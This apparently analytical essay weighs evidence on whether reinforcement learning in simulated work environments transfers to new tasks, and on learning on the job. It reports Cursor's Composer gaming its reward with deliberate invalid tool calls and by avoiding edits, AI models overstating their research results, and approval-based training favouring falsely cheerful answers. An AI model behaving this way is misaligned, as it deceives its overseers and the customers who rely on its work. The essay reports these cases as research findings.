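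The gain on Toolathlon was 60% as large as the gain at the simulated company, even though Toolathlon includes tasks such as managing servers and grading coursework. The two tests have different scales, so this ratio is only a rough guide. Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, a company that sells environments, credit the realism of their environment. But they didn't train the same model in a less realistic one, so any practice at calling tools might have produced as large a gain. They also break down the Toolathlon results by type of work only for the trained model, so readers can't tell which types of work improved.

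Changing the training can improve transfer. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised small models' average scores with unseen tools by about one point, while a method that gives the model cues about its typical failures produced a gain 2.2 to 4.3 times as large. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tested models on two types of household chore that were left out of training. A model trained the ordinary way completed 58% of one type and 36% of the other, and a model trained to explore scored about 23 and 14 points higher. Training in more varied environments also helps, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score in four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first 500. Weak transfer therefore seems to result partly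 from how developers train models, and not just from reinforcement learning itself.

The gains also depend on the program through which a model calls its tools. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) compared models trained to imitate 8,000 office trajectories in one of two such programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Each model did better in the program it was trained in. The Claude Code model scored 24.2 against 16.1 on a test run in Claude Code, and the OpenClaw model led by 6.2 points on a test run in OpenClaw.

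### New occupations

*GraphForge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on whether gains carry over between occupations. The researchers trained a Qwen model to imitate 2,169 trajectories of office work, then had a judge compare its GDPval deliverables with those of the same model before this training. The training data included only 13 of GDPval's 44 occupations.

| GDPval tasks | Number | Trained model's win rate (ties count half) | 95% interval |
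|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation in the training data | 65 | 69.2% | 58.5–80.0% |
| Occupation not in the training data | 155 | 73.9% | 67.1–80.3% |

There is no sign that the model did worse in occupations it had not trained on. If this held generally, a developer could leave most occupations out of training.

But the training data can leave out an occupation and still include the activities it involves. The training tasks covered 466 work activities in 15 of 16 sectors, and people in many different jobs reconcile figures or summarise reports. Every task also had the same general form, with the model reading files and producing a document. A stricter test would leave a whole sector or kind of activity out of training and measure whether the gains carried over to it.

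The training was also imitation. Su and colleagues then trained a model on the best of its own attempts, which is closer to reinforcement learning, but its GDPval rating rose by only 7 to 11 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The customer-support experiment is better evidence about reinforcement learning itself, but it covers only one occupation. *LegalOne* (2026) offers a hint that gains can carry over to general reasoning. Its model improved at general reasoning even though its reinforcement learning used only legal data, which surprised the researchers.

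### Longer work

There is less evidence about task length. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* reports that models benefited from longer training trajectories. This supports including long tasks in training, but it doesn't show whether a model trained only on short tasks can manage a long one.

Some transfer from short tasks to long ones is likely, because small gains in per-step reliability compound. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it will finish a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time. If practice on short tasks raises its reliability to 99.5% per step, its success rate on the 200-step task will rise to 37%. This works only if the long task consists of the same kinds of steps. Closing the quarter's books, for example, also requires remembering in the third week why someone reclassified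 a payment in the first, which a model can't practise on a short task like a revenue table.

### Work without clear checks

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training on chat prompts, with rewards from a learned model of human preferences, improved performance on mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer checker. But when the reward came from a checker, progress on open-ended requests levelled off whatever the prompts were, and the largest gains needed both open-ended prompts and a learned reward.

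If this holds for office work, training on the memo would help with the revenue table more than the reverse, which is an argument for paying for tasks that are hard to grade. That is a large extrapolation, however, because the models in the study wrote single replies without tools or files.

Gains on open-ended work can also come with losses. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks by 6.4 points but lowered its score on MedQA, a medical exam, by 2.6. In the subject it had trained on, the model covered more of the rubrics' criteria, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Imitation caused a larger drop, of 12 points, in an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA's hardest questions.

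### From mathematics to other work

Training on mathematics has had mixed effects on other work. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. In *GCPO* (2026), GRPO training on mathematics hardly hurt code generation but cut one model's score for tool use by 15 points. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that mathematics training improved one version of its model by 4.5 points at reasoning with specialist knowledge, but every version trained with reinforcement learning got worse at carrying out procedures, which is a large part of office work.

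Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture with a simplified model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In their analysis, long training leaves only the strategies that the most closely related training tasks favour, in the same proportions as before. If $S$ is that set, $M$ is the set of strategies that work on a new task, and $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training, the chance of picking a strategy that works becomes

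$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose a model faced with an unclear invoice looks up the records 50% of the time, makes an estimate 30% of the time and asks the client 20% of the time. Training then eliminates asking and keeps the other two in the same proportion. On a new task where the model should look up the records, the chance that it does so rises from 50% to 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. On a new task where it should ask the client, the chance falls from 20% to zero. Real training isn't this absolute, but thousands of simulated tasks with nobody to ask could teach a model not to ask.

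### New abilities or old ones

Whether gains transfer is connected to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities or mostly makes it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, pass@1 should rise, but the model from before this training should catch up at large $k$.

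Reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt without increasing the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical experience with this kind of training, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved in 64 attempts fell by about three. Zhao and colleagues also saw the share solved in 64 attempts fall in models they had built from scratch.

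There is also evidence that training can produce new abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and the trained model did better in two attempts than the original did in 16. Cheng and colleagues found that after training, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts usually fell in mathematics but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved before training.

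They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these approaches may not have been new to the model, since an approach that the untrained model used 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 attempts 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶).

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the untrained model would fail at a problem however many attempts it had, which no experiment can fully test. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the starting model. One model may already write a sound credit memo sometimes and need only to do so more often. Another may be able to calculate the cash flow and read the loan terms but never combine them, and a third may not know what cash-flow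 coverage is. Qu's experiments with three small models show that mastering the parts doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning can teach the combination, so training on a list of basic skills may not be enough to cover the tasks in the economy.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities only when something else, such as search, interaction or new information, lets the model reach behaviour it couldn't reach before. Environments with files and tools can provide these, which might explain why the search agent gained more than models doing school mathematics.

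The distinction matters less to employers than to researchers. A model that gets a reconciliation right once in 64 attempts is useless if nobody can tell which attempt was right, so making an existing ability dependable is valuable. It also makes broad transfer more plausible, because a habit like rechecking totals is useful in many jobs. But training on other tasks can't bring out facts that were never in the model's training data.

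### Inventing a training method

In a demanding test of novelty in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them.

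Prime Intellect got a similar result when it gave agents a research problem without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

This is surprising given what models did in mathematics the same month. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch reported. The model was clearly doing more than repeating what people had already worked out.

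The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. Epoch AI set only one problem, which a model with a 9% chance of success would fail 91% of the time. OpenAI also used a different, unreleased model for the mathematics. That model could check a proof by reasoning, whereas testing a training method means paying for noisy experiments.

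The mathematics problems were probably new and much harder examples of a familiar kind of work, since labs have trained models on mathematics for years. The mathematics results suggest that training can help a model solve problems much harder than those it trained on. Epoch AI's result suggests that this is harder to achieve when feedback is slow and expensive, though that result is based on only one problem.

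Neither case can show whether a model trained on bookkeeping would be good at contract review. The developers haven't published what these models were trained on, so outsiders can't tell how far either problem was from the training tasks. Both problems also had a clear goal and a way to measure success, which office work often lacks.

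## Would learning on the job make this training unnecessary?

Nair conceded that continual learning might change his conclusion that labs have to train models on economically useful work. Most current models don't keep learning after release. If such a model spends a week on a firm's accounts, it starts the next week with the same weights, and its only record of the first week is what it or someone else wrote down.

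Labs buy environments to build skills into models in advance. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, "making all this pre-baking pointless", or they won't, and then human-level AI isn't near. He pointed out that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever need.

Patel was arguing with reinforcement learning enthusiasts who expect human-level AI within a few years. The second half of the dilemma is a problem for them, but not for a lab that just wants to sell a model that does bookkeeping well. If models can't learn bookkeeping on the job, that lab has more reason to train them on it beforehand.

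So only the first half counts against the training, and it depends heavily on how soon models can learn on the job. Labs already retire tasks that become too easy for their models, so a set of bookkeeping tasks has to pay for itself within a model generation or two anyway. If it does, the money was well spent, even if models start teaching themselves bookkeeping three years later.

Patel also expects continual learning to arrive gradually. He compares it to in-context learning, the ability to pick something up from the prompt, which GPT-3 had and labs are still improving. He thought labs would probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026, but that matching people might take another 5 to 10 years. In the meantime, a model might learn a firm's account names on the job but still need to have practised reconciling accounts during training.

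### Teaching a common skill once

Even if models could learn everything on the job, it might be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it. Suppose a lab trains a model to use an accounting program, spending $300,000 on a replica of the program and $200,000 on 200 tasks. Without that training, each firm would have to pay someone $50 an hour to spend five hours correcting the model. Training beforehand is cheaper if more than 2,000 firms use the model with that program ($500,000/$250).

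Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but objects that much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist's work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher said they could easily train a model for that. But they would have to train it for the way this lab prepares its slides, and then do the same for the lab's next small task. A colleague could explain either task in an afternoon. Patel thinks a normal day contains about a hundred such tasks, so no fixed set of skills could automate even one whole job.

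That is a good reason not to expect too much from training tasks, but it doesn't make them pointless. The biologist's assistant still needs to know what a macrophage is and how to use the microscope software, both of which are the same in thousands of labs.

The cost argument weakens if copies can share what they learn, as Patel expects they eventually will. The first firm would then teach the model its accounting program, and the other 1,999 would get the skill without having to teach it. Patel also expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand copies working as consultants each learning a great deal and the next thousand learning less.

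Patel's comparison also understates how long and expensive human training is, even if people don't rehearse every program. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's earlier essay of June 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that many employees cost more than they earn for years, and that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. He thinks a company willing to invest that much in training a model for one role could get much further than Patel supposed, especially if the model passed unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as a new employee would.

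### Whether practice can teach a model to learn

Barnett and colleagues predicted that training in enough varied environments would produce a model that adapts quickly to work it has never practised. If they are right, labs will get a model that learns on the job through the training that Patel called pointless.

Patel set out this reply at length, then criticised it, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). On this view, a model that has completed millions of tasks in thousands of environments will have learned how to orient itself, recover from errors and pick up new information within a session. Employers often say a new employee takes six months to become useful. If six months of work could fit into the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once), the model might not need to change its weights at all.

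Memory is one obstacle. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token in its context. An agent that processed a million tokens each working day would accumulate about 125 million in six months, which would take up 40 terabytes, compared with 0.14 terabytes for the model's weights. Patel mentions several ways to compress this memory, so he doesn't think it rules the approach out.

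Patel is more doubtful that practice will transfer far enough. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was explaining why performance drops as text gets longer, and that drop may not be good evidence about skills. The experiments on transfer are better evidence. They show that variety helps, but they measured performance on new tasks, not how much a model improves during its first months at a firm.

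Patel's other objection, which is close to Reed's, is that a lab can't replay an election or the growth of a company a thousand times to find out which decision made the difference.

But Patel's June essay gives this training a much better role than his December one did. It describes the training as what makes an agent competent enough to be sent out for real experience, where it can learn things that no lab could simulate. This answers the first half of his dilemma. A model that can't do any of a bookkeeper's work won't learn much from working as one, for the same reason that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

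### Reinforcement learning that resembles learning at work

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that learning on the job has to be different in kind from reinforcement learning. In a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, which Zvi quotes, he guesses that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they see it themselves. A developer could train a model on both kinds of signal.

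Greenblatt thinks learning on the job works worse for models than for people because models learn too little from each experience and are bad at judging their own work in a way that stays reliable once they are trained to score well on those judgements. He considers both differences of degree and expects them to shrink.

The second weakness is very large at present. A bookkeeper closes the books 12 times a year and is usually much better at it by the third or fourth time. With GRPO, a model would need a whole group of attempts at the same month's books before it learned anything. This is a difference of degree, but it can still be large enough to make learning on the job impractical. Greenblatt himself thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning instead.

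Patel describes a method that does this, called on-policy self-distillation:

1. The model works through a long session and picks up, in its context, how the firm does things.
2. The training software uses the model with that context as a teacher, and the same model without it as a student.
3. The student attempts the work, and the software compares the probabilities that the two give to each token.
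4. The software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

This method needs no grader, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one reward for the whole attempt. However, the student will learn any mistake the teacher picked up during the session.

Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which the model builds a simulation of a customer's work and practises in it. He compares this to EfficientZero, a game-playing program that rehearsed dozens of imagined games for every real step and could probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. If dreaming worked, models would still need practice environments but would build them for one customer at a time, and the problems with machine-built tasks and faulty graders would remain.

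After hundreds of updates by imitation or distillation, models start to lose general abilities they had learned earlier, according to Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten. He said this in September 2026 on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, as 张 reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less and so preserves more of these abilities, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Brown similarly distinguishes refining a skill, which reinforcement learning during deployment can do, from putting a lot of new knowledge into the weights.

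Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls this forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They think the world is far more complex than any simulator, and that synthetic data is a big mistake. They reject pre-built practice much more thoroughly than Patel does, but they also have a competing product to build.

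### What customers' requests show

Developers can learn from deployment even before they have a model that learns as humans do. Brown explains that the requests people send to a working product show the actual task distribution. For example, a lab with a bookkeeping product can count how often users ask for a reconciliation and how often they ask for an explanation of one, which a lab building tasks from a list of occupations would have to guess.

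Customers' requests don't show whether the model's work was good, so developers use what customers do next as a substitute for a grade, though all of these signals are ambiguous.

| What the customer does | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the work | It looked right | The customer didn't check it |
| Leaves it unchanged for weeks | It was good enough to keep | Nobody has used it since |
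| Edits it heavily | Something was wrong | The customer prefers another style |
| Sends an annoyed reply | The model misunderstood | The customer changed the request |

Brown also wants to turn failures in deployment into new training tasks, and to use records of real sessions to make simulators more realistic. Training environments would then still be used, and deployment would supply material for them.

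### Two cases from Cursor

Cursor has published figures for two models that it trains on customers' behaviour. The simpler one is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

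$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Suppose programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions. They would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than learning to write better code.

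Composer, Cursor's programming agent, is an example closer to professional work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns customers' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version on its own tests and releases it. Using real sessions avoids the need to simulate the programmer, which is harder than the fairly easy task of simulating the programmer's computer.

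In a test that assigned customers at random, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, annoyed follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a share of 60% would rise to about 61.4%. With a new version every few hours, small gains could add up, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates produced these gains.

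Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

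Jackson and colleagues argue that a model learning on the job would find it harder to get away with cheating than one in a simulation, because real customers notice when their work isn't done. This is fairly convincing when the customers are programmers, who run the code, but less so when a customer asks for a credit memo because they can't assess the loan themselves.

Cursor, the company with the best-documented feedback loop, still builds simulated environments to train in alongside it. Cursor said more complex reinforcement learning environments were one reason a later version, Composer 2.5, improved.

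### Delay, privacy and pleasing the customer

Programmers usually react to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect less frequent but clearer feedback as agents take on longer tasks, because customers will be judging a finished result. In other jobs the wait is far longer. If a bookkeeping mistake is found a year later, at the annual audit, a developer on Cursor's schedule could have replaced the model about 1,750 times in between. The feedback would be harder to learn from because it would describe an old model's behaviour, and this kind of training works best on the current model's own attempts.

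Privacy limits how widely a developer can share what a model learns. A model trained on one law firm's negotiations might reveal the firm's tactics or its clients' terms when it works for a rival. The developer could give each firm a separate copy, but each would have very little to learn from. A firm whose staff make 1,000 requests a day would need about 1,100 years to make as many as Tab handles in one day. Patel notes that the successful products of this kind have learned the same thing from all their users, though Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

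Training on customers' approval can also reward bad work. Suppose business owners ask whether they can afford a loan, and they can't. They approve of an honest warning 60% of the time. If the answer is a cheerful yes, one in four notice the mistake and disapprove, and the rest approve 90% of the time. The cheerful answer then gets approval 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the time, so training on approval would favour it. Patel's picture of late 2027 has this weakness, because an agent works with someone for a week and the base model absorbs what the agent learned if it gets a thumbs up.

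Tasks built in advance can correct for this, because an expert who knows the loan is a bad idea can write that into the rubric. This is a reason to keep such tasks even if models become very good at learning from their customers.

### What changed in November 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel in a 2025 comment that Zvi quotes. He expected AI to speed up AI research once it could outperform the best programmers, so that abilities like flexible learning on the job would arrive years sooner than they otherwise would. He gave even odds of such learning by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. On this view, labs need a model with the fairly narrow skills of an AI researcher before they need to solve continual learning.

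In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build human-level AI. He added that labs weren't acting as if they believed this would happen, because automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. The second point is weak, because a lab can sell access to a model that makes slides and use the money to pay for research.

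Patel has since changed his mind about the first point. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's sudden success in mathematics was a major reason for the change. He thinks AI research also rewards persistence and the ability to combine known ideas, and that understanding why a method works matters less there than in mathematics.

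Although Patel changed his forecast, he still said 11 days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that current models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He now believes a narrow system can do the research that fixes these weaknesses.

Cindy Wu had objected that turning vague goals into data and environments that a model can't game is most of the work of building human-level AI. Patel replied that the people who improved data were mainly machine learning researchers who weren't experts in other fields. In a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, better data explained more of the progress in pre-training between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did, and the data had improved mostly through filtering and synthetic text.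 But this is evidence about pre-training. Reinforcement learning on contracts or credit memos needs someone to define good work, and labs have been paying lawyers and bankers to do that.

Later that month, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who had moved from Mechanize to Google DeepMind, and summarised their forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo expects models' need for so much data to "melt away" as research accelerates. Erdil doubts that AI can make such rapid progress with a fixed supply of computing power and non-synthetic data.

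These dates affect how long work-like tasks will be worth buying, but they have little bearing on whether training on them is effective. If Kokotajlo is right, most of the tasks' value has to come in the next two or three years. By Erdil's median estimate, labs could keep needing them for more than a decade.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence of AI speeding up AI research doesn't show that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else, because it might still have to collect data from other fields. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it closely. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* also predicts slower progress where results are hard to check. It predicts that developers will eventually find it worth paying for expensive data on long tasks where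 such work is valuable enough.
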